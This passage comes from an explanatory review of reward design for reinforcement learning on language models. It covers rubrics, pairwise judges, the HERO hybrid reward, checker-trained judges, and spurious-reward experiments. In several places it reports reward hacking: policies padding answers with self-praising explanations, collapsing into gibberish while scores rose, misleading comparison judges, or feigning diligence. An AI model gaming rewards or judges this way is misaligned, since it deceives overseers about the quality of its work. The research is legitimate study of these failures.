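The usual penalty does little to stop this because it averages over the answers the policy still writes. Suppose each of the five styles starts at 20%. A policy that drops four of them has a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6, which a developer might consider mild. KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the starting policy's answers, so it becomes infinite if a style disappears completely. When the researchers used this as the penalty, the model kept much more of its range.

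Jiang and colleagues found no sign that their reference-based rewards made answers more alike than a reward model did. They sampled five answers to each request and measured how much the wording overlapped. The overlap was 24.0 for their method and 23.9 for the reward model. This measure can detect repeated phrases but not repeated ideas, so it would miss the similarity between condolence letters that followed one plan in different words.

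### Comparing drafts with one another

A developer who sees the ladder letter can add a criterion against irrelevant details, then another for each new fault the policy learns, with no obvious end to the list. Someone comparing the ladder letter with the supper letter doesn't need a list, because whatever makes one worse is in the text. Comparisons also work when every draft meets all the criteria and so gets the same score.

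*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its training on such comparisons. The policy writes a group of drafts for each request, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. A judge, which is a language model trained on people's preferences, compares each draft with the reference. It writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two. A draft that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If the reference is so good or so bad that nearly all the results agree, the algorithm discards the group. For example, it would keep a group of 16 with 4 wins and 12 losses but discard one with 3 wins and 13 losses. The reference improves along with the policy because it is one of the policy's own drafts.

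The researchers trained a second copy of the same 32-billion-parameter model with a reward model that scored each draft separately. Early in training, that copy began to produce gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public test, against 8.29 for the copy trained on comparisons. On the company's own test, whose scores agreed better with people's judgments, it scored 2.83 against 3.84. Reward models often give higher scores to answers that include an explanation of how well they meet the request. Such explanations made up 22% of the text from the copy trained on scores, compared with 4% from the other.

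The judge in these comparisons agreed with people on 57.5% of pairs of creative writing, while the reward model agreed with them on 64.7%. Training on the less accurate judge still gave better results. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge's accuracy on existing answers poorly predicts how reliable it will be in training.

However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of comparing, because one judge wrote critiques while the other gave only a number, and the two copies were trained with different algorithms. The evidence from human readers is also weaker. Jia and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on a model that already wrote well. In 166 cases, people preferred the version trained on comparisons 47 times and the original model 13 times. When the version trained on comparisons was matched against the one trained on scores, people preferred it 28 times and the other 18 times,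 with 120 ties, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

### One criterion at a time

Training can also combine rubrics with comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared every pair of drafts in a group on one criterion, such as whether the plot was coherent, and a draft's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, they added another criterion, up to 13. The newest criterion got half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

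The interval of 100 steps came from an experiment in which the researchers trained models for 200 steps on a single criterion, which served as a substitute for quality. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 of the final model's stories with stories from the untrained model, and preferred the final model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2, rather than the annotators, compared the final model's stories with those of a model trained on an ordinary rubric, and preferred the final model's 71.4% of the time.

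The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately, on stories and on HealthBench:

| Training | Story wins against the untrained model | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All criteria at once, compared | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, scored | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, compared | 73.9% | 14.6% |

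Comparing replies accounted for most of the improvement on stories, but added only about one point on medical questions once the criteria were introduced gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of criterion involved. A judge can decide fairly reliably whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, so little is lost by scoring replies one at a time. There is no fixed scale for how believable a story's characters are, so the judge does better with two stories side by side. One of the outside judges, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the trained model's stories a slightly lower average score than the untrained model's (40.0 against 40.8) but preferred them in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

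Introducing criteria gradually seems to have protected variety. Training on a fixed rubric reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, to 73% of its starting value. The stories also became more repetitive and occasionally contained stray symbols. The full method kept 93% of the entropy, and its stories were less repetitive than the untrained model's. When the method used comparisons but didn't introduce criteria gradually, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps, so comparisons alone did not prevent the loss.

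A calculation in the paper shows why variety among drafts matters for learning as well as for readers. When a judge picks the better of two drafts, the expected gain over picking at random is the average difference in quality between the drafts, multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. If drafts differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gain falls to zero if all the drafts become equally good, and turns negative if the policy learns to fool the judge into picking the worse draft more than half the time.

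Comparing answers takes a lot of compute, however. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria active the judge must give at least 364 verdicts for a single prompt. Comparison also doesn't rule out reward hacking, since policies have learned to mislead judges that compare answers as well as judges that score them.

### What a written standard offers

The best argument for rubrics is that anyone can read them. A reward model trained on comparisons may favour long answers for years before anybody notices, because the preference is hidden in billions of parameters. If a rubric gives 90% of its weight to including things, readers can see that. A doctor can object to one criterion and a patient can ask for another without knowing any machine learning. Mahmoud and colleagues could find out which criteria their policy had neglected because the rubric listed them separately.

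Separate criteria also let a developer treat facts and taste differently, as Coyne recommends for human raters. The developer can weight a wrong dose so heavily in a rubric that graceful writing can't make up for it, whereas it could in a single overall preference.

Rubrics can also direct training to particular weaknesses, which comparisons can't identify if they record only which draft won. Hou and colleagues propose a method that finds the important criteria most of a policy's drafts miss, then gives the policy those criteria as hints while it writes extra drafts. Training then teaches the policy to write the best of those extra drafts without the hints. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised average scores by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one.

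Rubrics work best where experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain and avoid. Experts can do this for much of medicine, but not for much of what makes a condolence letter good. Even when an answer can be checked, its correctness doesn't always determine how valuable the work is. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not that anyone has reason to care about it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

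## Combining correctness checks with preferences

Many developers train on correctness checks and preferences together, because neither correctness nor good writing guarantees the other. They then have to decide what to do when the two signals conflict, as when a reward model gives its highest score to an answer that fails the correctness check. Some give the check priority, and others use each signal only on the tasks that suit it.

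### Pairs made from checked answers

One approach keeps a training method designed for preferences but replaces the rater with a checker. The policy writes several answers to a maths problem, and the checker marks each one as correct or incorrect. DPO then trains the policy on pairs in which a correct answer is preferred and an incorrect one is rejected. Because each pair needs one of each, a problem produces no pairs if its answers are all correct or all incorrect, and the policy never learns from a choice between two correct answers.

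Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used such pairs to compare DPO with GRPO on the same maths problems and checker. They started from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary DPO uses answers generated before training, while in online DPO the model being trained generates new ones at every step. They also tried intermediate versions that updated the answer-generating model only every few steps.

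They repeated the comparison on 1,000 requests people had sent to ChatGPT. Many of these requests have no right answer, so a reward model scored the policy's answers, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. GPT-4o judged the results in the last two columns.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed answers | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
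| DPO, answers from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On MATH-500, online DPO, which trains on fresh answers from the model, scored 5 points higher than DPO on fixed answers. GRPO differed from online DPO by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Slightly older answers also worked, as updating the model that generates them only every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9. In chat, fresh answers again accounted for much of the gain, and online DPO beat GRPO on one test but lost to it on the other. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one, or adding the DPO and GRPO losses together, made no substantial difference in maths. These results all come from one starting model.

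The two methods may perform alike because GRPO also compares answers. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows this for pass/fail rewards. If the policy gets a question right with probability p, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). GRPO multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability ratio, which is its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises the average. Right answers make up a share p of the total, so without the cap on updates and the drift penalty, this average simplifies to

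√(p(1 − p)) × (average ratio of right answers − average ratio of wrong answers)

Like GRPO's update, DPO's loss depends on a difference between a right answer and a wrong one, although DPO uses logarithms and measures change from the starting policy. GRPO also has a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the policy's answers to a question that are right. This factor is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.3 when 10% or 90% are, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. So the checker scores each answer separately, but GRPO uses the scores only to compare answers to the same question.

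The source of the labels can matter far more than the choice between pairs and groups. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other mathematical objects, and varied only the checker. Before training, the model averaged 13.3 on a range of maths and science tests. After training, it averaged 16.3 with the rule-based Math-Verify, 9.5 with a small model trained to check answers, and 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. On an easier set of problems, mostly with numerical answers, the three checkers led to scores between 28.7 and 30.5. A developer whose answers are hard to check would therefore probably gain more from a better checker than from switching between DPO and GRPO.

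### Correctness first, then preference

Pairs made from checked answers say nothing about which of two correct solutions is clearer, or which of two failed ones came closer. Tao and colleagues designed a reward called HERO, short for hybrid ensemble reward optimization, that keeps the checker's verdict and lets a reward model make finer distinctions. It sorts the answers to a question into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to fit a narrow range:

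reward if rejected = −a + 2a × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

reward if accepted = 1 − b + 2b × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest scores are those within the same set, and a and b control the width of the two ranges. Suppose a and b are both 0.1 and the policy has written four answers. The last column shows the result if the developer instead averaged the checker's verdict (0 or 1) with the reward model's score.

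| Checker's verdict | Reward model's score | HERO reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Right | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Right | 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The plain average gives the highest reward to a wrong answer. With HERO, rejected answers get at most 0.1 and accepted ones at least 0.9, whatever the reward model's scores. GRPO turns the four HERO rewards into advantages of −0.78, −1.18, +0.78 and +1.18, compared with −1 and +1 from the checker alone. However, if the checker wrongly rejects a right answer, the reward model cannot raise its reward above that of an accepted one.

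Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, using a reward model, a checker, or HERO, which combines the two. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, the model scored 66.3 with HERO, 54.6 with the reward model alone and 57.1 with the checker alone. On problems with easily checked answers, the scores were 62.0, 56.4 and 58.3 respectively. HERO's lead on the hard-to-verify problems was much smaller with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.6 with HERO, 28.7 with the reward model and 30.3 with the checker.

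Combining the two rewards with fixed weights did not help. The researchers gave the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight, and scores on the easily checked tests ranged from 55.9 to 58.7, about the same as with the checker alone. One likely reason is that a reward model's scores have no fixed scale and can grow during training. When the researchers trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. If a developer combines raw scores, a wrong answer that leads by more than 9 points on the reward model's score will outrank a right one even when the checker has 90% of the weight.

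Some of HERO's gain may come from correcting the checker's mistakes rather than from anything like a preference. The checker rejected about a third of right answers in the team's audit, and a reward model can recover some of them. When the researchers instead used a 7-billion-parameter language model as the checker, with no reward model, it reached 62.5 on hard-to-verify tests, more than half of the way from 57.1 to HERO's 66.3. It did not improve results on the easily checked tests. The reward model had also learned mainly from maths problems with checkable answers, so its scores are largely estimates of correctness. The researchers did not test whether readers' taste could refine a verdict in the same way.

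### When every answer fails

HERO also produces a reward when the checker rejects every answer, a case in which the policy would learn nothing from the checker alone. Using the reward model to rank only the rejected answers helped more than using it to rank only the accepted ones. It raised scores from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-verify ones.

But in these groups the reward model alone determines the advantages. The narrow range doesn't limit its influence, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose eight rejected answers have rewards spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. The standard deviation is about 0.065, so the top answer has an advantage of +1.53, and narrowing the range to 0.001 wouldn't change that. With an ordinary checker, a right answer in a group with two right and six wrong would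 have an advantage only slightly larger, +1.73.

The reward model is often good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In groups that contained both, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time on average. In about 14% of these groups, however, the reward model did little better or worse than chance. These figures don't show whether it can tell a promising wrong answer from a hopeless one, a distinction that matters when every answer in a group is wrong.

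When a policy was trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and almost to zero by step 150, while its reward kept rising. After training on the same kind of problems, HERO scored 56.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 54.2 for the checker alone. That lead was only a quarter of its lead after training on easily checked problems. A developer could use the reward model only in groups where at least one answer passes the check, but the policy would then learn nothing from the problems it always fails.

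### Comparing failed attempts at a repair

An agent that fails to repair a program may still have found the faulty file and reproduced the bug, while another may have edited unrelated code. If both repairs fail the tests, each gets a reward of 0. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the policy itself to tell such attempts apart.

The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and the tests pass or fail each one. The same model then judges pairs of failed attempts. It sees the commands the agent ran in each attempt, what happened, and a known correct repair that the agent never sees, but not the agent's private reasoning. It decides which attempt made more progress towards the real bug, for example by gathering useful evidence or making sensible edits, and whether its preference is slight, clear or strong.

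A Bradley–Terry model, which gives more weight to stronger preferences, turns these comparisons into scores. Failed attempts with scores close to the average get no adjustment, and other failed attempts get a bonus or penalty of up to 0.15. Attempts that pass keep a reward of 1. The researchers used a method related to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the adjustments stay small. In a group of eight failures, the best attempt gets an advantage of at most about 0.17. If two of the eight had passed, each would have had an advantage of about 0.86 from the test results alone.

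The table shows the percentage of real software problems that two Qwen models solved after training, averaged over three evaluation runs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and SWE-bench-Live Lite has 300.

| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With comparisons | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
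| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The comparisons improved every score in the table and average accuracy on a third benchmark, for agents working in a command line. The gains are modest, though. The larger model's 1.1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the 1.7-point standard deviation between evaluation runs of the model trained only on tests. These standard deviations also don't measure how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

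Two controls suggest that the judge's rankings contributed to the gain. Random adjustments of the same size left accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.9% compared with 31.0%. Longer training didn't explain the gain either, because the smaller model did better after 270 steps with comparisons than after 400 without them. The comparisons added about 20% to training time.

Ranking successful attempts was less useful. The smaller model solved 32.0% of the problems when the judge ranked only successes and 33.1% when it ranked both successes and failures, which was no better than ranking failures alone. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from ranking answers that the checker rejects. Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt against a list of criteria and ranking the whole group at once, but neither clearly improved results in early tests.

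The judge's quality remains a concern. Every ten steps, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the comparisons. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, and it fell somewhat late in training. An agent could in principle learn to look diligent, for example by running tests and ignoring the results. In a group with at least one success, the size limit keeps this from earning more than a working repair, but in a group of failures the reward depends only on the judge's comparisons. The method as tested also needs a known correct repair for every training task, so it can't be used unchanged on problems that nobody has solved.

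### Choosing the reward by the kind of task

Developers can also choose whichever signal suits each prompt, correctness checks or preferences, instead of combining both in a single answer's reward. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes this in detail for an open 10-billion-parameter model that handles text and images.

If the task is to locate an object in an image, a program measures how close the model's answer is to the correct position. For other checkable tasks, GPT-OSS-120B compares the answer with a reference. It can recognise equivalent expressions and can withhold the reward from a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. To choose these tasks, the developers had GPT-OSS-120B verify each prompt four times and kept only those on which all four checks agreed. They then sampled 24 answers to each prompt and removed those that the model always or never got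 right.

For open-ended prompts, a judge compares the model's answer with one from a stronger model, writes out its reasoning and gives a score. Separate penalties apply for mixing languages and for unjustified confidence. If the answer contains an invented reference or link, its reward becomes zero. The model trained for 600 rounds on checkable tasks and then for 300 on open-ended ones.

The rule about invented references matters for prompts that mix fact and taste. A developer would probably send the question about a painkiller and blood-pressure tablets to the preference judge, which might give a higher score to a reassuring answer with the wrong dose. A factual check that can cancel the whole reward limits this danger by letting correctness overrule preference, as HERO does. But a check for invented references could still miss a false claim about the dose if the answer cited a genuine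 reference.

StepFun tested its choices of image encoder, optimiser and architecture separately, but not the split between rewards, so it is unclear how much the split contributed to the model's good results. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Omni-Thinker, which combines rule-based rewards with rubric-guided preferences for dialogue and writing.

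Lanchantin and colleagues compared joint training on maths problems and chat requests with training on either alone. In the joint training, they put both in the same batches, using a checker to score the maths and a reward model to score the chat. The two rewards have different scales, but this doesn't matter because online DPO uses them only to choose the better and worse answer in each pair.

| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
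|---|---|---|---|
| Maths or chat alone, whichever the test measures | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

One model could therefore learn from both signals with little or no loss in maths and some gain in chat. The researchers suggest that the checker helped in chat because both chat tests include maths and coding questions. However, the joint run used 50,000 chat requests and the chat-only run used 1,000, so the extra requests alone might explain the gain.

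### Judges trained on checkable answers

Correctness checks can also improve the judge instead of rewarding the policy directly. Aggarwal and colleagues had the policy, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, write 16 answers to each of a set of hard-to-verify problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer right or wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to judge these answers. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label, and 0 otherwise. The training set had 18,774 examples, balanced between right and wrong answers.

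The trained judge then supplied the reward for the policy on 3,000 problems, without reference answers in the main experiment. The policy did better in competition maths than policies trained with a standard reward model or with Math-Verify, and its lead was largest when the training problems were hard to verify. A version of the method also did better than a reward model on chat requests.

Even on easy problems, this kind of judge can flag faulty steps that a final-answer check would miss, because it reads the whole solution. It can also compare answers with each other. With eight answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the other seven, again in both orders, takes only 14. StepFun similarly compares every answer with a fixed reference.

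It was important that the judge be considerably more capable than the policy and that it learn from that policy's own answers. Judges trained on other models' answers gave less useful rewards. So did GPT-OSS-120B when the researchers only prompted it to judge, even though it is larger than the trained judge and had supplied the labels.

Both conditions limit where the method can help. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger judge available. The policy's answers also change during training, so a judge trained on early answers may not recognise later mistakes. Developers could retrain the judge on newer answers, but they would need fresh labels each time.

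For open-ended tasks, the method replaces right-or-wrong labels with quality scores from a stronger model. This rewards the judge for agreeing with that model, and the judge may learn to overlook the same things. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a related method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which trains a judge by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. *Writing-Zero* adapted this method to train a judge of creative writing. The rule can test whether the judge chose the same poem as a human rater, but not whether that poem is better.

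Practice on algebra could still make a judge more careful with the factual parts of an open-ended answer, such as the dose in a reply about painkillers, but it wouldn't obviously help the judge choose between two poems about goldfish.

### What each design leaves open

| Design | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of right and wrong answers | Training on a choice between two equally correct answers | The checker's mistakes, and problems the policy always fails |
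| Reward model used within each verdict | A rejected answer earning more than an accepted one | The reward model's mistakes when every answer fails |
| Policy compares its own failed attempts | Learning nothing from tasks where every attempt fails | Attempts that only look diligent, and tasks with no known solution |
| Reward chosen by task type | Judging maths by taste, or poems by a correctness check | Requests that mix fact and taste |
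| Judge trained on checkable answers | Some persuasive mistakes that a simple rule or reward model would miss | Matters of taste, and policies as capable as the judge |

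## Whether training carries over between checkable and open-ended tasks

A developer needs both correctness checks and preferences only if each teaches something the other doesn't. If practice on algebra also improved condolence letters, or practice on ordinary requests also improved algebra, a developer might be able to rely mostly on one kind of training. Published results conflict on how much carries over, partly because many come from comparisons of models that differ in several ways at once.

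### Comparisons that change too much

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared other groups' maths-trained models with their own, which they had trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model. Across four tests of chat and creative writing, the maths models averaged 8 to 37 points and the chat models 42 to 54. This is only weak evidence that maths training does little for conversation, because the models also differed in their prompts, rewards and starting points. Two of the maths models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and all the chat models had first imitated answers written by Google's Gemini.

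The same results include a fairer comparison, between two models that both began as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had only learned to predict text, and went straight into reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, the maths model scored 35.4 and the chat model 54.0. On creative writing, the maths model scored 53.2 and the chat model 54.0. A third copy, trained to imitate Gemini without any reinforcement learning, scored 69.5 on creative writing. Imitation therefore explains much of the chat models' lead in writing.

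Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They started with one 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to imitate Gemini's reasoning and answers, then trained copies of it in different ways for 120 steps. WildBench scores answers to users' requests from −100 to 100.

| Further training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
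| Maths with a checker | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat with a reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both, in alternating batches | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Almost nothing carried over in either direction. However, in a repeat of the test on a version that answered without reasoning first, chat training raised the MATH-500 score from 13.0 to 18.8, about two thirds of the gain from maths training. Even this experiment changed the prompts and the reward together, so it can't show which made the difference.

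### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One set of prompts was competition maths, another was web questions, mostly about science and engineering, that had reference answers, and the third was chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

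The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which was given the request and the answer but no reference answer. Nearly everything else stayed the same. Every run used PPO, made 15 passes through its prompts, and limited answers to 3,072 tokens. The AIME column averages three years of the competition, and MBPP tests programming.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
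|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The table has no row for chat with a checker, because the chat requests have no reference answers.

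On MATH-500, all five trained models scored within about two points of each other. The chat model came within 0.6 points of the model trained on maths with a checker, although only 4.4% of the chat model's prompts, about 220, were about maths. On AlpacaEval, the chat model scored more than twice as high as the maths model.

The open-ended scores depended on the combination of prompts and reward. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were maths and 12.7 when they were web questions. Two correct solutions to an algebra problem may differ in little besides layout, so a model may learn little of use from a reward model's preference between them. Answers to a question about economics or history can differ in more ways. Collecting more checkable questions didn't help much. General-Reasoner-4B, a model from another group, was trained with the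 same kind of checker on 46 times as many web questions and scored 30.3.

These gains didn't come simply from seeing more text about maths or chat. When Yin and colleagues trained the base model to imitate 5,000 worked maths solutions, its MATH-500 score fell to 65.8. When they trained it to imitate 5,000 conversations, the score fell to 46.2.

The model trained on maths with the checker kept a small advantage over the chat model on the hardest maths and on some code. It led by 2.6 points on AIME and 4.7 on MBPP, a programming test, but by only 0.6 on HumanEval, the other programming test. The AIME lead may be partly luck, because when Yin and colleagues trained one of their mixed models twice with different random seeds, its AIME score differed by 1.5 points between runs. Its MBPP score didn't change.

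### Larger models, other families and mixtures

Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model and training | MATH-500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no further training | 68.4 | 8.5 | 43.1 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
| Maths with a checker | 82.4 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
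| Chat with a reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, no further training | 43.6 | 2.8 | 51.4 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Maths with a checker | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.6 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

The main pattern held in both. The checker's lead on AIME reversed in the larger Qwen model, but its lead on MBPP appeared in all three models. The MBPP lead is odd because MBPP tests programming, and the maths prompts contained almost none.

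Maths training raised the small Qwen model's AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points but the Llama model's by only 2.5. The Qwen base model had never learned to hold a conversation, and it wrote until it hit the length limit on a quarter of the Arena-Hard requests before maths training and on 3% afterwards. Much of the apparent transfer from maths to chat may therefore be a base model learning to finish an answer. Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama model had already learned this from Gemini, which may be why maths training did not improve its chat scores.

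Training on maths and chat together produced most of both gains.

| Training of the small Qwen model | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths with a checker, half chat with a reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths with a checker, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
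| Chat with a reward model, then maths with a checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

In the first two rows, using the checker for the maths half lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points but did not noticeably lower the Arena-Hard score. These results depend partly on how the researchers scaled the rewards. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's. Online DPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for joint training, avoids this scaling problem, but PPO does not.

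The two-stage runs trained on 5,000 prompts in each stage, twice as many as the others, so the 83.2 can't be attributed entirely to the order of training. A second stage of maths lowered the chat model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while a second stage of web questions lowered it only to 60.4.

### Gains from a coin flip

Chat training would be expected to improve chat, but it is less clear how it could improve maths almost as much as training with a maths checker does. Perhaps the base model could already do most of the maths and needed only a little training to show it.

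The best-known evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with a series of progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
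| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any final answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin flip, which carries no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards usually failed on other model families. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and several Llama models did not improve or got worse.

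Shao and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Its answers were right 61% of the time when they included code and 28% when they didn't. After training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

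In a simpler test that involved no training, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy by 15 points but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Rival explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to favour a habit to GRPO's cap on updates. A coin flip pushes each answer up as often as down, so the pushes should otherwise cancel. With the usual setting, raising a token's probability by more than a fifth in an update brings no further gain in the training objective. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise by 10 percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. This lets common habits increase more than rare ones. When the researchers removed the cap, the model did not improve reliably, though scores in some runs rose or fell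 by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the cap. In their runs, accuracy often rose without the cap and could fall with it. The cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the cap's contribution. They argue instead that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so rewards assigned by coin flip reinforce fewer mistakes.

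Their argument explains why strong models train more steadily, but less clearly why they improve. They calculate that in a group of G answers with c correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' advantage by c(G − c)/G on average. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are. The average loss equals the advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards don't, on average, push the model towards correct answers.

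Memorization is a third explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

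Chen and colleagues answer that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, because random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. But they also report signs that both the base version of that Llama model and the stronger model had been exposed to MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

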